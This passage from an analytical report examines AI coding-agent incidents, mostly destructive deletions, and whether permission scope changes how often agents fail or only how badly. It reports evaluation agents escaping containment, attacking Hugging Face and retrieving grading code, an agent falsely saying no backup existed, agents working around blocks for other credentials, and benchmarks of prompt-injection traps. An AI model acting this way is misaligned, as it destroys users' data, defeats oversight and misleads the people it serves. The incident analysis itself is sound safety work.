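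Neither side reports any permanent loss of data. Narrower permissions would presumably have stopped the deletion or sent it to a reviewer, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Something other than the agent's role kept the fault in one region's Cost Explorer from spreading to storage, databases or other regions.

### Home folders, test databases and a broken link

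Several later cases are smaller and less well documented, but they show the same kinds of slip recurring.

In July 2026, users of Codex reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Typically, the model tried to redefine `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary directory, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This most often happened when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without its sandbox or automatic review.

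Because the vendor confirmed the pattern, this is better evidence than a single complaint. Sottiaux's account supports the conclusion that a sandbox greatly reduces the damage from the mistake, but not that broad access makes the mistake more common. If a sandboxed agent issues the same command, the operating system refuses it and the folder survives, so the user has nothing to report. The mistake could therefore be equally common with or without a sandbox.

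Two August cases, each involving one developer's machine, look similar. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* (2026) describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (2026) attributes the loss to a collision between variables, after an automatic safety measure had switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8. In both cases, as with Codex, the agent had a legitimate reason to delete something but got the location wrong. Blocking all deletion would also have prevented the task, so it is more useful to restrict where the agent may delete.

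#### A production database in place of a disposable one

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes a deletion on July 28, 2026. A developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to the production database of a personal project, hosted on Supabase, and asked it to repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a toolkit for managing such changes. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it can empty. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address as the address of the shadow database, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

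The only source for this case is one Reddit user's account. The incident database lists three reports, but the other two retell the Reddit post. If the story is accurate, the agent got a single address wrong, and that address led to real data only because the developer had supplied it. If the agent had been given a login only for a test copy, the same command would have emptied that copy instead. The developer also complained that weaker models had never wiped the developer's database. One deletion, compared with an unknown number of sessions without one, can't show whether Opus 5 makes such mistakes more often.

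#### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted most of a Windows project. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (2026), the agent was repairing software for analyzing historical stock-options data. One of its tasks was to rebuild a testing environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder in one place appear in another. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted those too.

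The French site Developpez.com gives the exact count, 48,218 files in 103 seconds, in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* (2026), and attributes the deletion to a clean-up script that the agent had written. At that speed, about 470 files per second, there was little chance of anyone stopping the deletion halfway. It also damaged the project's Git data, and the file history was unrecoverable. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, and SC Media UK both report that Reddit users criticized the developer for keeping no remote backup. All these reports are based on that one developer's account.

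Restricting the agent to the project folder, the usual limit, would not have helped much here, because the live files and the Git history appear to have been inside it. Its access would have had to be limited to the testing environment. A simpler way to save the history would have been to keep a copy of the repository that the agent could not access.

### A television season that an agent may not have deleted

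On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had erased the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. This was the most widely repeated story of that autumn, but it may not belong with the other cases. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) relays the report that the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the completed edits beyond recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (2026) gave the same account.

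TV4, the show's broadcaster, denies that AI deleted the season and attributes the loss to human error and a failed backup, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) also reports the denial. Whatever the cause, the season needs a complete re-edit, and its premiere has moved from November 22 to 2027.

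This case can't reliably be counted as an agent's failure, because the competing accounts come from anonymous sources and an interested party. It is still a useful comparison, because if a person deleted the edits, an ordinary mistake by someone with access to the only usable copy did as much damage as an agent's would have. A working backup elsewhere would have limited the damage in either case.

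### Agents that got out of their test environment

All of these agents used access that someone had given them or left available. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents went beyond an environment meant to contain them. The published findings concern intrusion and disclosure more than deletion, but the incident is included here because of what the agents reached.

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also ran commands on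 OpenAI's own research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This differs slightly from a headline in SC Media UK, which describes them as colluding to cheat. In both accounts, the agents acted deliberately rather than getting a file path wrong by accident. OpenAI can reverse the changes to evaluation settings, but it can't undo the disclosure of the grading code to the agents that read it.

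It's hard to say how much damage narrower permissions would have prevented, because the intended permissions were already narrow. The agents' effective authority was much wider, including other agents, another company's systems and their developer's own computers. An estimate of the blast radius based on the permissions OpenAI meant to grant would have missed all three. The case also doesn't fit well with models that assume an agent makes random mistakes and a fixed boundary determines the damage. These agents worked to get past the boundary, so their goals partly determined how much they could reach.

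### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the two August home-folder cases, which resemble the Codex case. Every entry in the column on narrower access is a judgment, because nobody reran these incidents with less access.

| Case | The error | Within reach | Loss and recovery | Same error, narrower access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Destructive commands during a freeze | Live data in a shared database | About 2,400 records; Lemkin recovered them | An empty test database | Lemkin's account; Replit confirmed the deletion |
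| Kiro, December 2025 | Deleting an environment to recreate it | A production service, through an overly broad role | An outage of 13 hours; service returned | A refusal or a review | Amazon confirmed the outage and the role; unnamed sources on Kiro's choice |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | `terraform destroy` with the wrong state file | The whole platform and its snapshots | 2.5 years of records; AWS restored them in 24 hours | Servers to rebuild, database intact | Grigorev's word |
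| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleting a volume to fix a credential mismatch | The whole hosting account | Three months of records; Railway recovered them within days | A refusal | Crane and Railway |
| Codex, July 2026 | Deleting the home folder instead of a temporary one | All the user's files | Personal files; recovery unknown | A refusal by the sandbox | OpenAI confirmed the pattern |
| Supabase project, July 2026 | Production address given as the scratch database | The production database | 22 tables; developer recovered or rebuilt most content | An empty test database | One Reddit user's word |
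| OpenAI evaluation, July 2026 | Deliberate moves beyond the test environment | Hugging Face and OpenAI's research computers | Disclosure of grading code; irreversible | Unclear, since the intended scope was already narrow | METR and OpenAI |
| Windows project, September 2026 | Following links out of a test folder | The project and its Git history | 48,218 files; history unrecoverable | Little change, unless the limit was the test folder | One developer's word |
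| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Disputed | The finished edits | A season's editing; needs redoing | Unknown | Unnamed sources; TV4 denies an agent did it |

SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS all got their data back from copies that the owners had not planned on and that existed because of other people's precautions. Lemkin's agent had told him that no such copy existed. Grigorev's was invisible in his console, and Crane's was held by a company that could not say for more than a day whether recovery was possible. The developer of the Windows project had no hosting company to call and lost the history. The final losses understate how exposed these owners were, because the agents had reached every copy that the owners knew they could restore, except Crane's three-month-old backup.

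### Who was to blame

The people involved have blamed the model, the operator who set it up, and the company that ran the infrastructure, and they tend to assign blame in ways that serve their own interests.

Crane calls the PocketOS deletion a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design. Crane rejects the argument that a better model would have prevented it, because PocketOS was paying for a top model and had written explicit safety rules. Crane criticizes Cursor by citing its advertised guardrails for destructive commands and an earlier case in which an agent kept running commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". Crane criticizes Railway more strongly because its API could have blocked the request, while a prompt cannot enforce a rule. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion when it reported the recovery.

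This position leaves out Crane's share of the responsibility. PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file that its agent could read, and relied on backups that Railway's documentation described as vulnerable. Crane answers that Railway never warned that a token for domains could delete volumes. This is a reasonable defense of how PocketOS handled the token, but a weaker defense of its reliance on the backups, because the documentation contained a warning about them that Crane found too late to act on.

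Railway accepts part of the blame. Abdelwahab admits that the easiest path through its site produced a token with more access than the work required, and the company changed how its API handles deletions. But he also attributes much of the problem to how agents behave. He argues that a person knows production and staging are different, while an agent often does not, and that an agent that has made one mistake tends to keep going. He recommends Railway's own tools for agents and claims that their predefined set of operations makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent with a fixed list of tools can still use a permitted one on the wrong database.

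Amazon, which sells Kiro, argues nearly the opposite. It says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, which would mean that the harm came entirely from the access, not the agent. Amazon made a similar argument in a second correction, about outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of those incidents involved AI tools, that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let a user's error have "broader impact than it should have". Last Week in AWS, a newsletter that follows the company, mocked it for needing two such posts in three weeks.

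If the newspaper's sources are right, the outage required both an overly broad role and a decision to delete the environment, so "user error, not AI" is a false choice. Removing either cause would have prevented the outage. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same, but Amazon and Railway disagree about whether an agent is more likely to do it. Amazon treats the agent as interchangeable with any other tool, while Railway describes it as more prone to this kind of mistake than an engineer. Settling the question would require error rates for agents and people doing the same work, which neither company published.

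Grigorev is unusual in blaming himself. He had overruled the agent's advice to keep the systems separate, misplaced the state file and let the destructive command run. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he again takes responsibility and argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. Lemkin's position falls between blaming himself and blaming the vendor. SaaStr concedes that it never thought to check whether its databases were separate, but it believes Replit should have separated them, and Replit evidently agreed.

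A court may have to decide who is responsible for the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, as the Los Angeles Times reported that month in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, which would put the responsibility on OpenAI, the company that built the agents and ran the environment they left.

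## Attempts, effects and losses: three ways to count failures

Amazon and Railway disagree about whether an agent is more likely than an engineer to make a destructive mistake. Settling that first requires deciding what to count. Suppose the shop's agent has finished its migration and should drop a leftover copy of the customer table from staging, but it sends `DROP TABLE customers` to the production database instead.

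That command is an attempt, meaning a wrong and potentially harmful action that the agent issues, whether or not it takes effect. If the database server carries it out, it is also an effect, because stored data has changed. (Disclosing data would count too.) If the damage left after recovery costs more than a stated threshold, it is a loss event as well. With the threshold set at one day of staff time, the totals depend on the agent's login:

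| What the login allows | Attempts | Effects | Loss events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in production, including deleting the only backups, which the agent then does | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dropping production tables, with backups out of reach and an hour's work to restore | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reading and updating production rows, but not dropping tables | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Staging only, with every command redirected there | 1 | 1 | 0 |

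Every row has one attempt only because the example assumes that the agent sends the same command each time. Whether real agents do so is an empirical question. A permission changes the number of effects by definition, because it refuses actions, so no experiment is needed for the effects column. Fewer effects can also mean fewer loss events, since every loss event is first an effect. But a permission can change the number of attempts only by changing what the agent does.

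The claim that permission scope affects only the severity of failures, not their frequency, is false if "frequency" means effects, because a login that blocks most of an agent's wrong deletions reduces how many take effect. The claim is worth testing only if "frequency" means attempts.

The system that enforces the permission separates an attempt from an effect. Jarmak recommends testing this boundary by trying a prohibited write with the agent's ordinary login and requiring that system to deny it. If the model never issues the command, there is no attempt to count.

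Attempts also need a counting rule, because agents retry when refused. An agent that is refused a file read and then reads the file with `cat` has issued two commands, with one effect and arguably one mistake. Counting every command would therefore make tighter permissions appear to cause more errors. Counting sessions with at least one attempt avoids this.

The number of loss events depends on the threshold for counting a loss. Suppose separate backups cap the cost of any deletion at $5,000. An insurer who counts only losses above $10,000 would see the frequency of deletion losses fall to zero, while a manager who counts losses above $100 might see as many as before, but smaller. The insurer would describe the improvement as a change in frequency, and the manager would describe it as a change in severity.

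### How bad the reported failures are

Most evidence about failures in ordinary use comes from collections of incident reports, which lean toward loss events.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) assembled the largest collection of coding failures in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* They started with 16,586 issues from the GitHub repositories of 13 AI coding systems. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, which left 789. Three people then reviewed those and confirmed 547.

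Al Hasan and Biswas rated each failure on a five-point scale that combines damage with the effort of repair. They rated 150 failures critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 high, meaning severe harm that was recoverable with extensive manual work. Together these 326 cases make up 60% of the failures. Data loss occurred in 170 cases and a security breach in 101.

Severity varied with the task. Of the failures during bug fixing, 65% were high or critical, as were 68% of those during setup and configuration. More than half of the failures in documentation and optimization work fell into the lower three levels. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy", but their data can't support that because, as they acknowledge elsewhere, they cannot estimate how likely each kind of task is to fail. They found only that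 reported failures were more often severe when the task involved changing a system. They also sorted the failures by task rather than by permission, and an agent that writes documentation may have the same shell access as one that fixes bugs.

Even the 60% figure may misstate the share of failures that are severe. If developers reported 30% of severe failures but only 1% of mild ones, 60 severe reports would represent 200 severe failures, and 40 mild reports would represent 4,000 mild ones. Only about 5% of failures would then be severe. These reporting rates are invented, but nobody knows the real ones. Issue trackers are therefore unreliable evidence of both how often agents fail and how severe the typical failure is.

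Among cases where Zhong and colleagues knew the outcome, 40% involved permanent loss, with 23% losing everything affected and 17% losing part of it. Harm extended outside the project folder in 42% of cases, reaching system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) and secrets (13%). Confining an agent to its project, even perfectly, would therefore not have prevented the harm in the other 58%. The Windows project that lost its Git history was also harmed inside its own folder.

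### Real harm and demonstrations

Collections of failures often mix accidents with attacks that researchers staged as demonstrations. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a working attack and 83 described a weakness without showing any impact. The 547 failures in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection include at least one near miss, in which an agent relying on an outdated file proposed deleting working code.

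Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, make this distinction a required field. They gathered 602 candidate events from 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates and kept 487 records, each with a supporting quotation. Someone suffered a real consequence in 184 of them. That share depends almost entirely on how the event came to light:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
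|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If researchers published another 200 demonstrations next year, the share of records with real harm would fall sharply without any agent becoming safer.

The same mixture produces a misleading pattern in the registry's figures on autonomy. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 8% of those about assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. Attacks in the wild and accidents, which usually involve harm, account for 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents but only 7 of the 83 on assistants. Kumar and colleagues warn that, because of this difference in sources, the trend can't be read as an effect of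 autonomy.

Staged attacks also give a skewed picture of what goes wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reports, verified 244 and kept 199 in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. Of these, 72 involved real-world harm, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 28 came from vendors' evaluations, and 10 came from reports on attack campaigns. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, accounted for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 cases with real-world harm. In 62 of those 72 there was no attacker, and the most common harm was data loss, with 32 cases.

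METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is selective in another way. It lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach and deception. It would exclude a case in which an agent deleted data because it mistook production for staging, even if the loss was large.

The four larger collections compare as follows:

| Collection | Screened | Kept | Cases with real harm |
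|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 16,586 issues | 547 failures | Includes at least one near miss |
| Zhong and colleagues | Public reports of file misuse | 290 reports | 158 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 602 candidates | 487 records | 184 |
| Wang and colleagues | 253 reports | 199 incidents | 72 |

Adding up the rows would count some events more than once. For example, the SaaStr deletion appears in both of the last two rows, and the first two rows both draw heavily on GitHub issues.

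### How many incidents come from too much authority

Wang and colleagues attribute 27 of their 199 incidents (14%) to "unchecked authority", meaning that the agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require. By this count, permissions seem to account for a modest share of incidents.

The labeling rules make the count of 27 "unchecked authority" incidents an underestimate. Two language models, with a third to settle disagreements, chose one cause per incident and used "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fitted. An agent that deletes the wrong database therefore counts under "wrong target", which has 25 incidents, even if a narrower login would have stopped it. The DataTalks.Club deletion is one of these. Permissions could have limited the damage in many of the incidents labeled with other causes.

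Among the 72 cases with real-world harm, the two categories are much larger, with 23 cases of wrong target and 21 of unchecked authority. These counts are approximate, because when a model relabeled the 72 cases without seeing the earlier labels, its root cause matched the earlier one in 55.

It would be better to compare incidents by the access each agent had, but the records rarely include this. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, tool access is listed as unknown in all 487 records, and the sources for 390 of them contain no information on how any safeguard performed. Al Hasan and Biswas record 100 cases in which an agent got around an explicit access control. In those cases narrow permissions failed to hold, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents with broad permissions make mistakes.

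### Why none of this gives a failure rate

Incident collections can't give a failure rate, because they miss some failures and nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the monthly number of failure labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July. (One incident can carry several labels.) The increase is equally consistent with agents becoming less reliable that month, twice as many people using them, or users becoming readier to complain.

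Kumar and colleagues compare their registry to NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation safety. NASA merges multiple reports of one event and warns that its reports can't be used to estimate how often such events happen. A single good report from a pilot can still reveal a hazard that nobody had considered, and agent reports can likewise reveal an unsafe backup arrangement.

As with the Codex deletions, a refused command usually goes unreported, so broad permissions bias the numerator upward by producing more reports even if agents make the same mistakes.

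To see how large this effect could be, write the expected number of public reports as

$$\text{reports} = n \times a \times e \times l \times q,$$

where $n$ is the number of sessions, $a$ the share of sessions with an attempt, $e$ the share of attempts that take effect, $l$ the share of effects that become loss events, and $q$ the share of loss events that someone publishes. For simplicity, allow at most one attempt per session.

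Two hypothetical companies run the same agent on the same kind of work. The first gives it a production login, while the second gives it a login that blocks nine out of ten wrong deletions, and the few losses that still occur there are small. People write up one in four of the first company's losses but only one in twenty of the second's, because losing an afternoon's work is less interesting than losing a company database.

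| | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Attempts (0.5% of sessions) | 100 | 100 |
| Effects | 100 | 10 |
| Loss events (40% of effects) | 40 | 4 |
| Share of losses published | 1 in 4 | 1 in 20 |
| Expected public reports | 10 | 0.2 |

The first company generates fifty times as many reports as the second, although their attempt rates are identical. The second company's agents would have to go wrong in a quarter of all sessions, instead of one in 200, to produce as many reports. Someone who saw only the reports might mistake this difference for evidence that broad permissions make agents reckless.

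The severity-only claim is about the attempt rate, $a$, but a count of reports also depends on four other quantities. The bias doesn't refute or confirm the claim. If broad permissions raised the attempt rate by half, the increase would be too small to detect within a fifty-fold gap that has other causes.

The results also depend on who publishes the records. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in Kumar and colleagues' main analysis. When they left out the ten largest sources, the share of records with real harm rose from 24% to 40%. They disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. But they repeatedly reject the most alarming reading of their own figures, and they argue persuasively against using those figures as a rate.

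### What a benchmark counts

A benchmark solves the denominator problem by running agents on a fixed set of tasks and checking every run. The benchmark in *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) has 328 test cases, made by planting harmful content in 76 office-style tasks, each with a folder of files and a document to produce. The content could arrive in the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on skill, the agent's stored memory or a tool service. It was meant to cause one of nine harms, such as leaking data, gaining extra privileges or destroying something.

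They then ran every case once on each of the 20 combinations of four harnesses and five models, for a total of 6,560 runs. Each run used a fresh container with invented data and credentials. A checker then looked for signs of unsafe behavior that the researchers had specified in advance, and found them in 4,461 runs (68.0%).

Jarmak, who describes the study in a chapter on containing agents, notes that this does not establish a rate of incidents in production. The main reason is that every case contained a trap, so the 68% estimates how often these agents behaved unsafely when someone had planted harmful content in the task. Estimating a production rate would also require the share of real tasks that contain such content, which the benchmark doesn't measure. If that share were one in 1,000, the same agents would behave unsafely because of planted content in about 7 of every 10,000 tasks.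 If it were one in ten, they would do so in about 680. Neither figure would include mistakes that agents make without an attacker, which account for most of the real-world harm that Wang and colleagues found.

The average failure rate also depends on the mix of traps. Agents behaved unsafely in 99% of runs when the harmful instruction was hidden in an add-on skill, compared with 47% when it came through a tool service. These percentages exclude inconclusive runs and safe runs with no evidence that the agent encountered or recognized the trap, which raises the overall figure from 68% to 76%. A benchmark with more skill traps and fewer tool-service traps would have produced a higher average from the same agents.

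The setting also wasn't much like a workplace. The researchers automated the responses to the harnesses' permission prompts, so no person was there to refuse a suspicious request. They added no defenses of their own. But their simulated attacker couldn't watch the agent or adjust the trap during a run, as a real attacker sometimes could, so the rate could be higher than 68% in practice.

The main difficulty for the severity-only claim is the definition of an unsafe run. A run counts as unsafe if the agent made a prohibited attempt or if a harmful consequence followed, so a command that the system blocked and one that leaked a file can add equally to the 4,461. Because the total combines attempts with effects, it can't show how many attempts a permission stopped. It includes no loss events, since all the assets were synthetic.

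Comparing harnesses doesn't isolate the effect of permissions. Qwen3.7-Plus did best on every harness, and its unsafe share ranged from 58% in OpenClaw to 64% in Codex, again excluding the runs described above. Zhou and colleagues evaluated each harness as a package of prompts, tool formats, session handling and permission behavior, and any of these could account for the difference.

They found that the agent still completed the task in 97% of the unsafe runs. This helps explain why so many failures may never reach an incident collection, since a user who receives the requested document has little reason to look for a file that the agent sent elsewhere.

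Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating a cause by rebuilding 96 of their incidents offline as 108 test scenarios. Nearly all the scenarios had a matched control designed to remove only the hazard blamed in the original report. Agents using five different models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. These aren't production rates either, because the researchers put the hazard there, but the comparison shows that the hazard made harm more likely.

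Their reconstruction of the SaaStr deletion counted effects, since the researchers judged harm by what was left in the database. The agent had to fix a bug in a project whose tests shared a database with the live site, so running the tests to check the fix wiped live records. This happened in about half of the sessions. In the control, the tests used a temporary database, and all 15 sessions kept their records. An agent in a control session could run the same tests and lose nothing, so the harm rates alone don't show whether agents ran them equally often in both conditions.

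## Do permissions change only severity? The argument and its tests

None of the collections or benchmarks described so far compares how often the same agent attempts something harmful under wide and narrow permissions. The severity-only claim therefore rests mostly on an argument about how agents work:

1. Wrong actions come from the model, the task and the context, which is everything the model has received so far in the session.
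2. Systems check authorization only after the agent has chosen an action.
3. A change in permissions therefore leaves the agent's choices as they were.
4. It also leaves the behavior of the agent's operators, and of attackers, as it was.

If all this is true, the shop's agent will issue a wrong `DROP TABLE customers` equally often whichever login it holds, and the login will affect only how much damage the command does.

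### Where wrong actions come from

Reports of real accidents mostly fit the idea that the model, the task and the context produce the error. Zhong and colleagues listed the model among the causes in 168 of their 290 reports, and in 130 of those the model's action didn't match what the user wanted. One agent deleted files when its user had asked it to archive them. Another tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home folder instead, because `~` is shell shorthand for that folder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes internal incidents in which agents deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction and attempted migrations against a production database. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a narrower login would have made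 the agents less likely to attempt these actions.

Anthropic also lists honest mistakes about blast radius, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test resource. An agent can make that mistake only if it has access to a shared resource. In the reconstruction of the SaaStr deletion, running the tests was harmless with a temporary database, but the same choice became a destructive mistake with the live one.

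A defender of the claim can reply that attempts should be counted by the command, not its result, so that running the tests is an attempt in both cases or in neither. That rule is reasonable, but it limits the claim to the commands an agent issues, and most people have more than that in mind when they ask whether permissions prevent mistakes.

A bigger problem is that the context often contains signs of the agent's permissions. The harness sends the model descriptions of the tools it may use. Instructions may list what is off limits, a project file may contain a password, and a refused command returns an error message. If the context shapes what the agent does, as the argument assumes, permissions can also shape the agent's behavior whenever one of these signs reaches the model before the agent goes wrong.

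### A refusal comes before the next choice

Jarmak places enforcement below the model's instructions. The model may misunderstand the task or follow hostile text, but the authorization layer still receives a request from an identity with limited rights. For a single call, this fully supports the argument, because the database server can't influence a command that has already arrived.

But a session can include hundreds of calls, and the refusal of one call becomes part of the context for the next. Claude Code's auto mode relies on this. Anthropic explains that when the mode's classifier blocks an action, the harness returns the denial to the model and tells it to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.

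It is possible to work out how much difference this could make. Imagine running the same session twice, once with wide permissions and once with narrow ones, but with the same tools, instructions and random draws. The two runs are identical until the agent makes a call that only the wide permissions allow. If that call is the wrong action, both runs contain an attempt. One run can contain an attempt and the other none only if the narrow permissions refused something harmless first. Therefore

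$$|a_{\text{wide}} - a_{\text{narrow}}| \le r,$$

where $a$ is the share of sessions with at least one attempt, and $r$ is the share in which the narrow permissions refuse a harmless call before any attempt.

This separates two kinds of restriction that people tend to treat as the same. A rule that stops the shop's agent from deleting backups will hardly ever refuse harmless work, so $r$ is close to zero and the rule can't change the attempt rate much. A login that cannot read half the tables may refuse harmless calls frequently, and then the argument gives no assurance that the attempt rate will stay about the same.

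Even a small $r$ can allow a large relative change in the attempt rate. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial by the classifier. If all of those denials had stopped harmless calls, the attempt rate could have shifted by up to ten percentage points. With a starting rate of one session in 200, that would allow a twentyfold increase. What agents do after a refusal therefore matters a good deal.

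### Blocked and unblocked bank transfers

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, conclude that access to tools is itself a cause of unsafe behavior. They simulated a bank whose rules prohibited transferring more than $1,000 at once or splitting a larger transfer into pieces. Two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, received plain requests and requests with some added pressure, such as a claim of authority or an emergency. Each request ran in three conditions, for 1,500 runs in all. In one condition, the model could only write text. In the other two, it had a transfer tool, and the system let forbidden transfers through in one and blocked them in the other.

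With the tool, Llama broke the rules in 63% of plain requests and in 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral's rates were 0% and 76%. The text-only condition couldn't have had violations of this kind, because the model had no tool to call. Any violation in the other conditions would have counted as an increase from zero, so the comparison can't show that tools raise an error rate.

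In the text-only runs, Llama never advised breaking the rules, yet it often broke them when it had the tool. This hints that a model may behave differently when it can act, although refusing in words is easy when the model couldn't have made the transfer anyway. Mistral's written answers broke the rules in 18% of the emergency cases and 18% of those that required arithmetic, so the abstract's claim that both models complied perfectly in text is wrong. Comparing runs with and without the tool doesn't test the severity-only claim, which is about wide versus narrow permissions.

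Comparing the blocked and unblocked conditions comes closer to testing the claim. For Llama's arithmetic cases, Yu and colleagues report attempted violations in 82% of runs when transfers were blocked, and violations that took effect in 41% of runs when transfers were allowed. They conclude that enforcement suppressed about half of the violations. But if Llama had attempted violations in 82% of the unblocked runs, they should have taken effect in about 82% of those runs.

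The most likely explanation is that the comparison pooled the two conditions. It gives figures out of 100 runs, but each condition had only 50 for this kind of request. If 41 of the 50 runs in each condition contained a violation, pooling them gives 82 attempts and 41 effects out of 100. Llama would then have attempted violations equally often with and without blocking. The inequality above predicts this, because the system refused only forbidden transfers, which makes $r$ zero.

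That remains a guess, because the paper does not report attempts separately for the two conditions. Its one printed example also fits this guess poorly. Given the same $2,000 request, the model split the transfer in the unblocked condition and requested the full amount in the blocked one. The first call should have been the same in both conditions, because the inputs were the same and the researchers had turned off random sampling.

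### Failed calls and stronger tools

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested when agents use more privileges than they need. Each of its 544 scenarios had a task and six simulated tools, three with low privileges and three with high ones, and any of the six could do the job. For a question about a calendar, an agent might choose between a tool that only reads calendars and a workspace tool that can also open email and files. The low-privilege tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns, and the researchers recorded whether it used a high-privilege tool while a low-privilege one was still worth trying.

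Among 11 models, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in fewer than 10%. Such use became more common when low-privilege tools failed. GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

A refused permission is also a failed call, so narrow permissions could push agents toward stronger tools in the same way. However, a "permission denied" error gives a reason, unlike a dropped connection, so an agent might stop or ask instead. Yang and colleagues didn't test this because they deliberately used faults unrelated to privileges. They also gave the agent all six tools in every scenario, so their results show how agents choose among permissions they already have, not whether a wider grant leads to more wrong actions.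 Using a broad tool to read a calendar isn't necessarily harmful either, although it exposes more to any later mistake.

The study does point to a difference between two ways of narrowing permissions. If the shop removes the broad workspace tool from the agent's list, the agent will rarely if ever try to call it. If the shop leaves the tool on the list and has the server refuse the call, the agent may well try. Both restrictions protect the same files, but removing the tool also reduces attempts.

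Training made a large difference too. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer low privileges and to tolerate temporary failures, its rate of unnecessary high-privilege use fell to 27%. Prompt instructions also helped, but less once tools began to fail. Ordinary safety training cut another small model's score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary high-privilege use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. These results support the view that the model is a major source of wrong choices, and that anyone who wants fewer of them should work on the model.

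Anthropic has described internal incidents in which agents responded to obstacles in worse ways. After an authentication error, one agent searched through settings and configuration files for other tokens it could use. Another agent's deployment failed a preliminary check, and it tried again with an option that skips verification. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The PocketOS deletion also began with a credential that didn't work.

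In cases like these, a tighter permission could cause the attempt it was meant to make harmless. But these are selected incidents, and Anthropic also says that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user. It doesn't publish how often each happens.

### When nobody will review the action

Removing an approval step is one of the most common ways to widen an agent's permissions. If the agent's choices don't depend on its permissions, it should be just as careful after the step is removed.

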